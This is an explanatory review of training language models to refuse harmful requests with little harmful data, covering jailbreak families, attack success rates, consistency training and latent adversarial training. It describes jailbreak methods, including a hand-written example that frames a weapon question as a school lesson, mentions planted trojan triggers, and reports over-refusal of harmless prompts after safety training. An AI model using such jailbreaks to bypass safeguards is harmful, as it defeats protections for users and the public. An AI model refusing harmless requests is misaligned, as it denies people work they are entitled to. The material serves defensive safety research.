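# Training language models to refuse harm with few or no harmful prompts, and testing them on new jailbreaks

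## Harmlessness training, jailbreaks and the data they involve

A large language model is a program that continues text, and companies build chat assistants such as ChatGPT on these models. The models learn from so much public writing that they can produce instructions for a crime about as fluently as instructions for a harmless task. Harmlessness training is any training meant to stop a model from helping people do harm. Developers usually collect thousands of harmful prompts (requests that would help someone do harm if fulfilled) and train the model to refuse them.

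The data for this approach are unpleasant and laborious to gather, and the refusals it produces can often be bypassed with a jailbreak, an input built to make a model answer a harmful prompt that it would otherwise refuse. Several research groups have therefore tried using only a few dozen harmful prompts, or none, and training on something more general, such as character. Latent Personality Alignment (LPA), for example, trains a model on 66 short statements about personality. *Latent Personality Alignment* (Le, Williams-King and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues, 2026) present this method and report that the model then resists jailbreaks. How much these results show about LPA depends on what the model had learned beforehand and on which attacks the testers tried.

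### How a chat model is made

Olmo 3, a model family from the Allen Institute for AI, is a good example because its developers released the data and intermediate versions for every training stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). In pretraining, the model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens, largely from crawled web sources. A shorter stage, midtraining, then uses 100 billion tokens chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, and the developers mix in some instructions and worked reasoning. Further training on long documents produces the base model, which continues text competently but has no settled habit of answering questions or declining to.

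Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate sample replies to sample prompts. Olmo 3 then goes through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected. The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes an influential earlier method. Forty contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked outputs, and the researchers trained a separate reward model to predict the rankings and used its predictions as the reward. Olmo 3 instead uses what *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes as a deterministic, rule-based verifier, which can check,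 for instance, whether the answer to a sum is right.

Most deliberate refusal training happens in post-training, which is shorter than training the base model. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues report about 47 days for the base model and 9 for post-training.

### Where harmful prompts enter

Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, give about the plainest example there is. A user asks how to make a bomb, and the model replies: "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates many pairs of this sort. In preference tuning, the refusal is the chosen answer and a compliant reply is the rejected one. In reinforcement learning the harmful prompt arrives with no model answer attached, and the reward judges whatever the model writes. Yuan and colleagues multiply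 two scores between 0 and 1, one for safety and one for helpfulness, so

reward = helpfulness × safety.

A seriously unsafe answer scores 0 for safety and receives no reward, however useful it is. A bare refusal is safe but receives little reward, and a refusal that offers a lawful alternative receives more.

Safety data can be a small part of a model's post-training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the breakdown for Olmo 3. Olmo 3's supervised stage has 2.1 million examples, and about 3% of them come from the two sets classed as safety data, CoCoNot (10,957 examples) and WildJailbreak (49,965). In the preference stage, their share is closer to 10%.

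Even so, the change over post-training is large. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) gave the 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had another model judge the replies. The base model gave harmful help 39.0% of the time, which fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning. The rate rose again with preference tuning, and was 3.9% for the finished Instruct model. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) offers a possible reason for the rise. Its analysis of the same post-training data found samples that teach the model to comply with unsafe requests, and its tests also showed safety getting worse in the preference stage. Together, the two papers suggest that the ordinary data needs checking as well as the safety data, though neither shows that those particular samples caused the rise.

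### What the data cost

Three older published datasets give a sense of scale, though they reveal little about what the large companies hold today. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) released 38,961 conversations in which hired workers tried to make Anthropic's models misbehave. *BeaverTails* (2023) contains 333,963 annotated question-answer pairs but only 16,851 distinct prompts. WildJailbreak (2024) contains more than 262,000 prompt-response pairs, according to *AprielGuard* (2025).

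Ganguli and colleagues paid most workers between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, so wages for the whole dataset would have come to roughly $58,000 to $74,000 if everyone had worked at that rate. About 50 of the 324 workers produced some 80% of the attacks. Even a large dataset can therefore reflect the ideas of a few dozen people, which may be a bigger problem than the wages.

The work also exposes people to disturbing material. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) compares these testers with content moderators, whose repeated exposure to traumatic material has documented effects on mental health. It adds that testers face the further burden of role-playing with the model and helping to create the content. The workers in Ganguli and colleagues' project mostly enjoyed the task and reported no significant negative emotions, but they had clear warnings and could pick topics within their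 own tolerance. Workers whose employer assigns the topics might respond differently.

Annotators often disagree about which answers are harmful. In *BeaverTails*, they agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Refusals alone make poor training data. *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026) reports a diagnostic experiment in which five models were trained only on refusals. Within 10 to 30 training steps, all five refused more than 80% of harmless prompts. Developers therefore have to balance harmful prompts with harmless ones, and in that study the right mixture had to be found separately for each model.

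Finally, labels become outdated when policies change. OpenAI's earlier policy had models refuse anything that too closely resembled a request for advice on wrongdoing. Yuan and colleagues explain that the test is now whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a broad overview of how car thieves operate is acceptable. Existing training examples that refuse to give such an overview are now mislabeled.

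### Jailbreaks and why they work

Researchers group jailbreaks that work in the same way into attack families. The families below recur throughout the literature on LPA and competing methods. Testers include direct requests as the baseline, although these are not really jailbreaks.

| Attack family | Named methods | General idea |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct request | none | The attacker simply asks. |
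| Optimised strings | GCG, AutoPrompt | A search program with access to the model's internals looks for added text, often gibberish, that makes compliance more likely. |
| Template search | AutoDAN | A program varies a ready-made jailbreak text until some version works. |
| Rewording by another model | PAIR, TAP | A second language model keeps rewriting the request in the light of the target's replies. |
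| Persona prompts | many, often written by hand | The attacker asks the model to play a character who would comply. |

*Jailbroken* (2023) gives the standard explanation of why jailbreaks work, proposing two causes. The first is conflicting objectives. Training rewards the model both for following instructions and for being safe, and an attacker can set these two goals against each other. The second is a mismatch in coverage. Safety training covers only part of the huge range of text from which the model gained its abilities in pretraining, and on the rest the model is able to help but has not learned to refuse. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls this account a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for the failures as insufficiently understood.

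An example from Yuan and colleagues fits the coverage explanation well. They asked o3, an OpenAI model trained with refusals, two questions about igniting pyrotechnic material. They requested the same information both times but worded one question to sound slightly more malicious. The model refused that one and answered the other in full. Its refusal depended on the question's apparent intent and hardly at all on what the answer would contain.

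If the problem is coverage, adding harmful prompts helps only with the kinds of request the new prompts cover, which is the main argument for training on something broader. But 66 remarks about personality appear to cover far less than 50,000 jailbreak prompts, and they help only if the model generalizes from "I insult people" to requests about explosives, which has to be tested empirically.

### Counting successful attacks

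The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that get a harmful answer under a given attack. A lower ASR means a safer model. If a tester puts 200 harmful prompts to a model directly and 34 get harmful answers, the ASR for direct requests is 17%. If 54 of the same 200 prompts get harmful answers under GCG, the ASR under GCG is 27%. Le and colleagues measured these percentages for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, before applying LPA to it.

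Most of the numbers in this field come from one benchmark. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, assembled 510 harmful behaviours, 400 in text and 110 involving images, on topics that include cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, harassment and misinformation. They define the ASR of an attack g on a model f for a behaviour y as

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y),

where x₁ to x_N are the inputs that the attack generates and c is a classifier that returns 1 if the model's answer carries out the behaviour and 0 if it does not. For most behaviours the classifier is itself a fine-tuned language model.

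An answer counts as a success if the model clearly tries to do the harmful thing, even if it writes malicious code that would not run. The ASR therefore measures willingness more than danger. Mazeika and colleagues also found that, under the word-matching measures of earlier work, changing the length of the answer could shift the ASR by up to 30%. They fixed the length at 512 tokens. ASRs from papers with different set-ups are hard to compare.

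HarmBench sets aside 100 behaviours for development and 410 for the final test, and its rules forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test portion. The first large comparison covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but no attack worked on all of them. The models are long out of date, but the benchmark is still in use, including in both LPA papers.

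### What counts as a new attack

Papers on defences like to report success against "unseen" or "novel" attacks, and they use these words for at least three different things.

In some tests only the harmful topic is new, as when a model trained to refuse questions about explosives is asked about fraud. Le and colleagues report that LPA generalises to "unseen attack distributions", with the average rate of misclassified requests falling from 6.9% to 2.6% across six datasets. Those datasets are collections of harmful requests, so the result concerns new topics and gives little reason to expect resistance to new ways of disguising a request.

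A new attack family is a harder test. HarmBench trained a model against GCG and found that it became more resistant to every attack tested, but improved less against those unlike GCG, such as PAIR and TAP. It concluded that training against several diverse attacks might be necessary. LPA trains on no jailbreaks, so every family in the table is new to it in this sense. However, an attack can also influence a defence if the developers look at its success rate when they choose their settings. Strictly speaking, an unseen attack is one used neither in training nor in choosing settings.

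The hardest attacks to withstand are adaptive ones, which are designed or optimised against the particular defence under test. Merzouk and colleagues call their attacks adaptive because they ran GCG and AutoPrompt directly on the defended model, so the search could look for that model's own weak points. The term is fair, but this is a limited form of adaptation, because they used standard algorithms and did not redesign the attack around the defence, as an attacker who knows how it works could.

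### Few harmful prompts, none in this stage, or none at all

Claims about reducing harmful data need the same care. Some methods use few harmful prompts. Latif and colleagues, for example, set out to restore a reasoning model's safety with 30 distinct training prompts, scoring the model on refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones helpfully. Someone still has to choose the prompts, and the choice matters more when there are fewer of them.

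Other methods use no harmful prompts in the training stage under discussion, but this doesn't rule out safety data in an earlier stage. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), for example, includes a fine-tuning run with 10,000 general prompts and no safety prompts, but the model had already been trained on safety data during midtraining. The run tested whether the effect of that data would survive fine-tuning, not whether a model can learn to refuse without it.

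LPA belongs in this group. Le and colleagues start from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-2-7b-chat, which Meta had already trained to refuse. The Llama 2 model complied with only 3% of direct harmful requests before LPA was applied. Their statement that the model "never sees harmful examples during training" is therefore true only of the LPA stage. Merzouk and colleagues also use instruction-tuned models, but they explicitly limit the claim to "during LPA training". Both papers test whether personality statements can strengthen refusals that a model already has. They don't test the much bigger claim that the statements could create refusals in a model that has none.

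The comparison of dataset sizes also depends on which examples are counted. Le and colleagues report that LPA needs over 1,000 times fewer samples than earlier latent adversarial training, which trains a model to answer correctly while its internal activations are disturbed. Merzouk and colleagues report 75 times fewer. The smaller ratio seems to leave out the harmless examples. Le and colleagues' table lists about 4,500 harmful examples and 150,000 harmless ones for the older method, and 75 times LPA's 66 samples is 4,950. The smaller ratio is more relevant to anyone who mainly wants to avoid handling harmful prompts.

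In the Olmo 3 family, the RL-Zero variants come closest to a model trained with no harmful prompts at any stage. They go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, skipping the supervised and preference stages and the safety data used there. Latif and colleagues found unsafe rates on SORRY-Bench of 10.3% for the variant trained on instruction following, 35.1% for mathematics and 55.7% for general tasks, against 39.0% for the base model. Training without the safety data can evidently make a model more or less safe. Even these variants are not a clean case, because their base model was trained on trillions of tokens of web text, which presumably include both harmful questions and refusals to answer them, and on a midtraining mix that already contains instructions.

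A developer who trains only on personality statements still needs harmful prompts to test whether the training worked. Both LPA papers use prompts from HarmBench for this.

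## Choosing a small set of harmful examples

The most conservative way to reduce harmful data is to train on fewer, carefully chosen harmful prompts. A model that already refuses most direct requests probably learns little from another thousand of them. If a developer can find the examples the model gets wrong, training on a few hundred of them may work nearly as well as training on the whole collection.

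### Finding where refusal collapses

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, looked for such examples using a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They studied reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Some of these models comply with harmful prompts quite often, and the researchers wanted to know whether the models fail to recognise the harm or recognise it and comply anyway.

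They trained a probe, a very small classifier that reads the activations. At each token position j, the probe takes the activations hⱼ from the model's last layer and computes

refusal score = σ(W·hⱼ + b),

where W and b are fitted weights and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that the activations resemble those that come just before a refusal.

In the less safe models, the score climbed as they worked through a harmful prompt, then levelled off about as high as in models that refuse. It then dropped sharply over the last few tokens of the thinking, and the models complied. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Safer reasoning models, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no cliff.

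The probe's examples of refusal all came from harmful prompts and its examples of compliance from harmless ones, so a high score might partly reflect a dangerous topic rather than a coming refusal. But a further experiment makes the researchers' interpretation more convincing. They traced the drop to a small number of attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Switching off the 3% of heads most responsible brought the ASR below 10%.

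If the model comes that close to refusing, a little training might be enough to remove the cliff. The selection method, Cliff-as-a-judge, works as follows. The developer runs the model on every harmful prompt in a large pool and records the refusal scores during its thinking. Each prompt then gets a misalignment score,

MS = I − I′,

where I is the refusal score on the plateau and I′ is the score at the end, after any drop. A prompt whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.2 gets 0.7, and one whose score falls from 0.9 to 0.85 gets only 0.05. The developer ranks the pool by MS and fine-tunes the model on the top few hundred examples.

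Yin and colleagues tried this on two models that DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on a stronger model's written reasoning. They selected examples from a pool of 40,000 in the WildJailbreak training set. They compared their method with selection by keyword rules and with selection by LlamaGuard, a separate judge model. Each cell below gives the ASR for the 8-billion-parameter Llama version, then for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen version.

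| Training examples | Number | ASR, JailbreakBench | ASR, WildJailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 0 | 32.0% / 31.2% | 19.0% / 38.0% |
| Whole pool | 40,000 | 2.5% / 1.0% | 2.0% / 1.0% |
| Keyword rules | 21,566 | 1.0% / 2.5% | 5.2% / 2.4% |
| Judge model | 5,616 | 4.0% / 1.5% | 6.5% / 1.8% |
| Cliff-as-a-judge | 700 | 5.0% / 3.0% | 6.0% / 6.0% |

Yin and colleagues describe the 700-example models as comparable in safety to the others. This is fair for the Llama version, but the Qwen model trained on the judge model's selection let through less than a third as many WildJailbreak attacks as the 700-example Qwen model. Training on the small set did reduce accuracy less on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy fell by about one point or less, compared with 2.0 and 2.5 points after training on the whole pool.

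I would add a row to that table for 700 examples drawn at random. Without it, the experiment shows that 700 examples can be enough, but not how much choosing them by cliff score helped.

The method reduces only the amount of fine-tuning. Someone still has to collect the 40,000 examples, and the model has to process all of them before they can be ranked. The method therefore doesn't help a developer who wants to avoid gathering harmful prompts. It also requires access to the model's activations, which rules out models available only through a company's interface.

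Neither test contains an unseen attack. The jailbreaks in the WildJailbreak test come from the same collection as the training data, and Yin and colleagues used JailbreakBench only as a list of plain harmful requests.

### Using the model's own refusal as the target

Besides choosing the prompts, someone has to supply answers for the model to imitate. These become outdated when a company changes its policy, as OpenAI's answers to questions about car theft did. Consistency training avoids this by taking the answers from the model itself.

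Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, start with a plain harmful prompt that the model refuses. They disguise it with a jailbreak, for instance by asking for role-play, adding text before or after the request, or burying it in a long list of harmless ones. They then train the model to answer the disguised prompt as it answered the plain one. Formally, they minimise

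−log p(y | disguised prompt),

where y is the answer that the model gave to the plain prompt before training began. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with an unusual source of answers. Its name, bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), comes from earlier work on stopping models from being swayed by a user's stated opinion.

The plain prompts came from HarmBench. Irpan and colleagues kept a pair only if the model refused the plain version and complied with the disguised one, so every example shows a real failure. That left 830 to 1,330 pairs, depending on the model. HarmBench has only 510 behaviours, so many of those pairs must share a harmful prompt.

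They tested five Google models. ClearHarm and WildguardTest are sets of harmful requests, presented here as jailbreaks. The last column gives the share of harmless prompts that the model answered. Each cell shows the values before and after BCT.

| Model | ASR, ClearHarm | ASR, WildguardTest | Harmless prompts answered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 2B | 54.4% → 2.1% | 39.2% → 16.8% | 95.2% → 92.2% |
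| Gemma 2 27B | 71.3% → 3.5% | 44.4% → 17.4% | 93.3% → 90.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 88.8% → 33.7% | 51.4% → 20.3% | 98.1% → 92.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% → 11.0% | 55.5% → 18.4% | 97.1% → 89.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.8% → 2.9% | 47.2% → 8.4% | 98.1% → 73.1% |

These are large reductions for about a thousand examples. The main drawback is over-refusal, which was worst for Gemini. The last column is based on only 105 harmless prompts, taken from a part of WildJailbreak whose prompts look harmful, so a model that refuses a quarter of them would refuse far fewer everyday questions. Irpan and colleagues left harmless examples out of the training to compare the methods in isolation. They expect that the usual practice of mixing some in would fix the problem, but they did not test this.

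Several baselines did about as well. Direct preference optimisation reduced Gemini's ASR to 3.5% on ClearHarm and 8.1% on WildguardTest, but the model answered only 63.8% of the harmless prompts. Fine-tuning on refusals written by an older model was less effective than BCT on Gemini but much more effective on Gemma 3 4B, where the ClearHarm ASR fell to 3.9%. The main advantage of using the model's own answers is therefore convenience, since the developer can generate new ones automatically when the policy changes.

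In another version, Irpan and colleagues trained the model so that its activations on the disguised prompt matched those on the plain prompt, over the text the two prompts share at the end. This caused little over-refusal on the WildJailbreak prompts (Gemini still answered 95.2% of them) but stopped far fewer attacks, leaving the ClearHarm ASR at 52.2%.

The tests mix jailbreaks seen in training with unseen ones, and Irpan and colleagues don't report separate results for the two. The low overall ASRs still limit how high the ASR on unseen jailbreaks could be. For Gemini on ClearHarm, it was at most 5.8% if half of the prompts used unseen jailbreaks, and at most 29% if a tenth did. The result is encouraging, but developers can't use it to estimate how much protection to expect against a new attack family.

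### Correcting the model's own attempts

BCT fixes the target answers before training starts. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (Han, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2026) argues that this encourages a model to memorise surface features of its training examples. In the paper's alternative, the model writes an answer first and training then corrects it. "On-policy" means that the answers used in training come from the model as it currently is.

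The method needs two copies of the starting model. One copy, the student, sees the disguised prompt and writes an answer. The other, the teacher, never changes and sees only the plain prompt. For each token yₜ in the student's answer, the training compares the probabilities that the two copies give it:

δₜ = log p_student(yₜ | disguised prompt, answer so far) − log p_teacher(yₜ | plain prompt, answer so far).

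Suppose the student gives "Sure" a probability of 0.6 and begins its reply to the disguised prompt with it. The teacher, which is about to refuse the plain request, might give that word a probability of 0.001. The natural log probabilities then differ by about 6.4, and training makes the student less likely to answer the disguised prompt with "Sure". Nobody has to write or store a reference answer, because the teacher's probabilities provide the training signal.

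Han and colleagues used 100 harmful prompts from HarmBench, each with one jailbreak from PAIR. They tested on 100 other HarmBench prompts in the same format. They also ran an adaptive attack, training a separate 7-billion-parameter attacker by reinforcement learning against each defended model. The attacker had eight sessions of up to five attempts at each of 83 harmful prompts, and a single success counted against the defence.

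| Model | Fixed attacks: start / BCT / on-policy | Adaptive attack: start / BCT / on-policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 31.6% / 0.0% / 0.0% | 95% / 16.9% / 0.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8% / 4.1% / 0.0% | 100% / 12.0% / 1.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 36.2% / 0.0% / 1.1% | 94% / 0.0% / 0.0% |

The two methods' results are hard to distinguish on fixed attacks but differ on the adaptive attack for the Qwen models, which is the best evidence for the on-policy version. The paper's abstract and main text give different adaptive-attack figures for BCT; those above are from its detailed results table. With 83 prompts, an observed ASR of zero is still compatible with a true rate of about 4%.

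The result for BCT on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, is misleading. After BCT, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, fell from 62.6% to 3.5%, far below random guessing. A model this damaged may resist attacks only because it no longer gives usable answers. The amount of training may explain part of the damage, since Han and colleagues went through the BCT data between five and nine times, whereas Irpan and colleagues went through it once.

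The on-policy version preserved much more of gpt-oss-20b's ability, but Qwen3-8B dropped from 57.1% to 37.9% on GPQA-Diamond and from 80.8% to 59.2% on the mathematics test MATH-500. The "minimal capability degradation" in the paper's title therefore doesn't hold for every model, and few developers would accept Qwen3-8B's loss in exchange for better refusals.

Training on a hundred prompts is also more work than it sounds. Qwen3-4B made 18 passes over the data and wrote eight answers to each prompt on every pass, or 14,400 answers in all. Han and colleagues also had to generate extra jailbreaks until more than 90% of the training prompts had one that worked on the starting model, because the method has nothing to correct when the model already refuses.

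Han and colleagues did not test other attack families. They say that all their fixed attacks are role-play and scenario jailbreaks, and that they left out styles such as optimised suffixes and requests in cipher. The adaptive attacker searched much harder, but within the same family, because it began with example jailbreaks from the same PAIR collection and was instructed to look for creative framings and scenarios. The near-zero ASRs are therefore good evidence that the training covers role-play and fictional framing, but they give no direct evidence about the gibberish strings that GCG produces.

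### Efficient in what sense?

*EASE* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an "efficient" recipe for small models that run on phones and similar devices. "Efficient" here refers to the length of the answers, not the amount of training data. Training a model to reason about safety makes it harder to fool, but the model then tends to reason about every prompt. EASE teaches it to reason only when a prompt looks like a jailbreak.

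In the recipe's first phase, a larger reasoning model writes out safety reasoning for 10,000 direct harmful prompts, and the small model learns to imitate it. In the second, the researchers try 10,000 WildJailbreak attacks on the starting model and select 1,500 of those that get harmful answers. The small model learns to reason about these attacks, and to respond directly to 1,000 plain harmful prompts and 1,750 ordinary tasks. The recipe draws on about 21,000 harmful prompts, about 200 times as many as Han and colleagues used, but trains on only some of them.

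EASE did well by the goals it was designed for. It cut the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model's ASR on WildJailbreak from 42.8% to 6.9%, compared with 23.3% after ordinary refusal training. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, the EASE-trained model's answers averaged 31 tokens, compared with 317 for a model trained to reason about safety every time.

EASE also provides some of the evidence missing from the work on the refusal cliff. Shi and colleagues found that selecting attacks at random gave worse safety than selecting attacks on which the model failed. This supports choosing examples on which the model fails, but it doesn't show that the refusal cliff is the best way to find them.

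Shi and colleagues' tests go a little further beyond the training attacks than the others do. WildJailbreak is again a source of both training and test prompts, but they also tried attacks that were not in the training data: PAIR, PAP (a method of persuasive rewording) and jailbreaks written by people. Across three small models, the ASRs fell from 12–44% to 0–6%. Each rate is based on only 50 prompts, so one extra success adds two percentage points. The added attacks also resemble WildJailbreak's, whose tactics include fictional scenarios and assigned personalities. The tests again include no optimised strings.

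### When a small set is enough

These methods suit a developer who already has some harmful data and knows roughly which attacks to expect. For example, if a company finds that a new role-play prompt jailbreaks its model, it can apply that prompt to a few hundred requests that the model refuses when asked plainly, then train the model to give its original refusals. Consistency training suits this case well, provided the company adds harmless prompts to limit over-refusal and checks that the model can still do ordinary tasks. Cliff-as-a-judge better suits a developer who has a large collection of harmful examples and wants to spend less on training.

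All of these methods depend on earlier harmlessness training. Consistency training can only spread a refusal that the model already gives to the plain prompt. If the model's answer to that prompt is harmful, the training will make the model more consistently harmful. Irpan and colleagues filtered their data to prevent this.

I expect a small set to help less against attacks that nobody has anticipated. In HarmBench's experiment with GCG, protection was weaker against attacks unlike those in training, and a few hundred examples of one or two styles leave many other styles uncovered. A developer concerned about unanticipated attacks, or one with no harmful prompts, has more reason to consider a method that doesn't start from known jailbreaks, such as latent adversarial training, which LPA builds on.

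## Running latent adversarial training

In latent adversarial training (LAT), a program disturbs a model's activations in the most damaging way it can find, and the model learns to give the right answer anyway. LAT comes from ordinary adversarial training, which changes the input instead. HarmBench used the older method to train against GCG, and it was slow because text consists of separate tokens, so the program has to try a great many replacements to find one that helps the attack. Activations are continuous, so a program can calculate which way to push them. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) counted 2,570 passes through the model to build one attack by HarmBench's method and 20 to build one by adjusting numbers inside the model.

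### The objective and the two loops

To write down the objective, cut the model in two at one of its layers. The part below the cut, f, turns a prompt x into activations f(x). The part above it, g, turns those activations into probabilities for the answer. LAT adds a disturbance δ to the activations and looks for weights θ that solve

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ) ].

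The right answer to prompt xᵢ is yᵢ, and the loss L is large when the model gives that answer a low probability. The developer sets ε, the limit on the disturbance's length ‖δᵢ‖. The inner maximum is the largest loss that a disturbance within this limit can cause, and the outer minimum is over the weights, so training looks for weights that make that loss as small as possible. Without a limit, no weights could keep the loss small, because a large enough disturbance could replace the activations with those of a different prompt.

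Nobody can solve either part exactly for a large network, so training alternates between two loops. The inner loop is a search called projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Run the upper part of the model on the disturbed activations and compute the loss.
2. Compute the gradient, which gives the change in the loss for a small increase in each number in δ.
3. Move δ a step in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
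4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction. This is the projection.

The weights stay fixed throughout the search. In the outer loop, the program holds the disturbance fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss, as in any fine-tuning. The new weights have new weak points, so the search has to start again. In each training step, Merzouk and colleagues run 16 rounds of search and then 4 weight updates on the same batch. They disturb the input embeddings and layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 together, with ε = 6, and train only a small set of added weights.

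### A case with two numbers

Suppose the activations at the cut are two numbers, (2, 1), and the upper part of the model multiplies each by a weight of 1 and adds the results. The score is 3, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻³) ≈ 0.95 for the right answer, say a refusal.

The most damaging disturbance points directly against the weights, along (−1, −1), and a disturbance of length ε in that direction lowers the score by ε√2. A length of 1 therefore reduces the score to 1.59 and the probability of refusal to 0.83. A length of 3 reduces them to −1.24 and 0.22, so the model will probably comply.

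PGD finds this disturbance in two steps. With a length limit of 1 and a step size of 10, the first step goes from zero to (−0.47, −0.47). The second step would reach (−1.61, −1.61), which has length 2.28, so the projection shrinks it to (−0.71, −0.71), where it stays after further steps.

If ε is 3, the weight update has to increase the distance between the activations and the boundary at which refusing and complying are equally likely from 3/√2 = 2.12 to more than 3. Doubling both weights raises the undisturbed score to 6, but it also doubles the effect of every disturbance, so the worst-case probability of refusal falls to 0.08. Turning the weights to point the same way as the activations increases the distance only to 2.24, so the lower part of the model has to change as well. If it learns to produce (3, 3) for this prompt, the score is 6, and the probability of refusal is still 0.85 under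 the worst disturbance of length 3.

Another solution is a shortcut: add 5 to every score. The worst-case refusal probability for this prompt is then 0.98, but the model also refuses a harmless prompt with activations (−2, −1) 88% of the time, up from 5%. If the training data contain only refusals, the objective does not penalize this, so developers add harmless prompts.

### Searching with and without a target

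The objective above is untargeted. The search lowers the probability of the right answer, and it makes no difference which wrong answer replaces it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, used this form, and for a developer without harmful data it has an obvious attraction. It needs examples of good answers but no example of the failure it is meant to prevent. (The prompts may still be harmful. One of their sources was *BeaverTails*, many of whose questions are.)

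Casper and colleagues got their best results with an image classifier. On 18 kinds of attack absent from training, LAT improved the trade-off between robustness and ordinary accuracy 68% more than adversarial training on the inputs did. The results for language models were less consistent. They trained Llama-2-7b-chat on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text and planted trojans, which are keywords that trigger a fixed nonsensical reply. They then ran LAT on 10,000 desirable examples and measured how much of the bad behaviour remained. LAT removed the trojans better than perturbing the input embeddings did on one dataset and worse on the other. Some runs of both methods made the trojans more entrenched. Casper and colleagues did not test any jailbreaks.

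Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the search a target. Each training example has a harmful prompt, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. The search looks for the disturbance that minimises

−log P(r) − log(1 − P(c)),

which makes the harmful answer likely and the refusal unlikely. With that disturbance in place, the weight update minimises the same expression with c and r exchanged:

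−log P(c) − log(1 − P(r)).

The program perturbs activations only at the prompt tokens, in four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit on the perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues found that untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they compared the full method with ordinary refusal training, which uses the same kind of loss without any disturbance. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

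| Training | ASR, PAIR | ASR, prefilling | ASR, GCG | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 8.9% | 48.8% | 19.7% | 63.8% |
| Refusal training | 14.3% | 13.5% | 3.9% | 63.9% |
| Refusal training with disturbances | 3.3% | 6.8% | 0.9% | 61.3% |

Refusal training alone accounts for most of the improvement against GCG. The disturbances matter more against PAIR, where refusal training alone made the model less safe. The training data contained no reworded prompts from PAIR, so this result is some evidence that the full method protects against a new attack family. It is unclear how much of that protection comes from LAT, because the full method also disturbs the input embeddings. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the model with prompts they wrote by hand. In one of these, they asked about the history of a weapon, supposedly for a school lesson, and then asked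 how to make it.

The target therefore improves the defence but requires harmful data again, and every prompt now needs a harmful answer as well as a refusal. Sheshadri and colleagues used other models to generate this data. Mistral-7B wrote harmful requests based on examples in AdvBench, an existing collection. A model trained to be helpful answered them, and Llama 2 wrote the refusals.

### Disturbing the input embeddings

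Xhonneux and colleagues developed a closely related method, continuous adversarial training (CAT), shortly before targeted LAT. CAT perturbs the model at the earliest possible point, the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers into which a model first converts each token. As in targeted LAT, the search looks for a perturbation that makes a harmful answer more likely. It takes 10 steps, and the perturbation's size is capped at 5% to 10% of the average size of an embedding. The training loss has one term for making the refusal likely, one for making the harmful answer unlikely, and one for keeping up performance on ordinary conversations. The refusal is always "Sorry, I can't do that."

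Xhonneux and colleagues tested whether the disturbance is needed by running a variant of CAT without it on Google's Gemma model. The model became no harder to attack. With the disturbance, the average ASR across GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR fell for every model they tested. PAIR still succeeded often against two of them, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. Each ASR comes from only 40 prompts, so small differences between models mean little.

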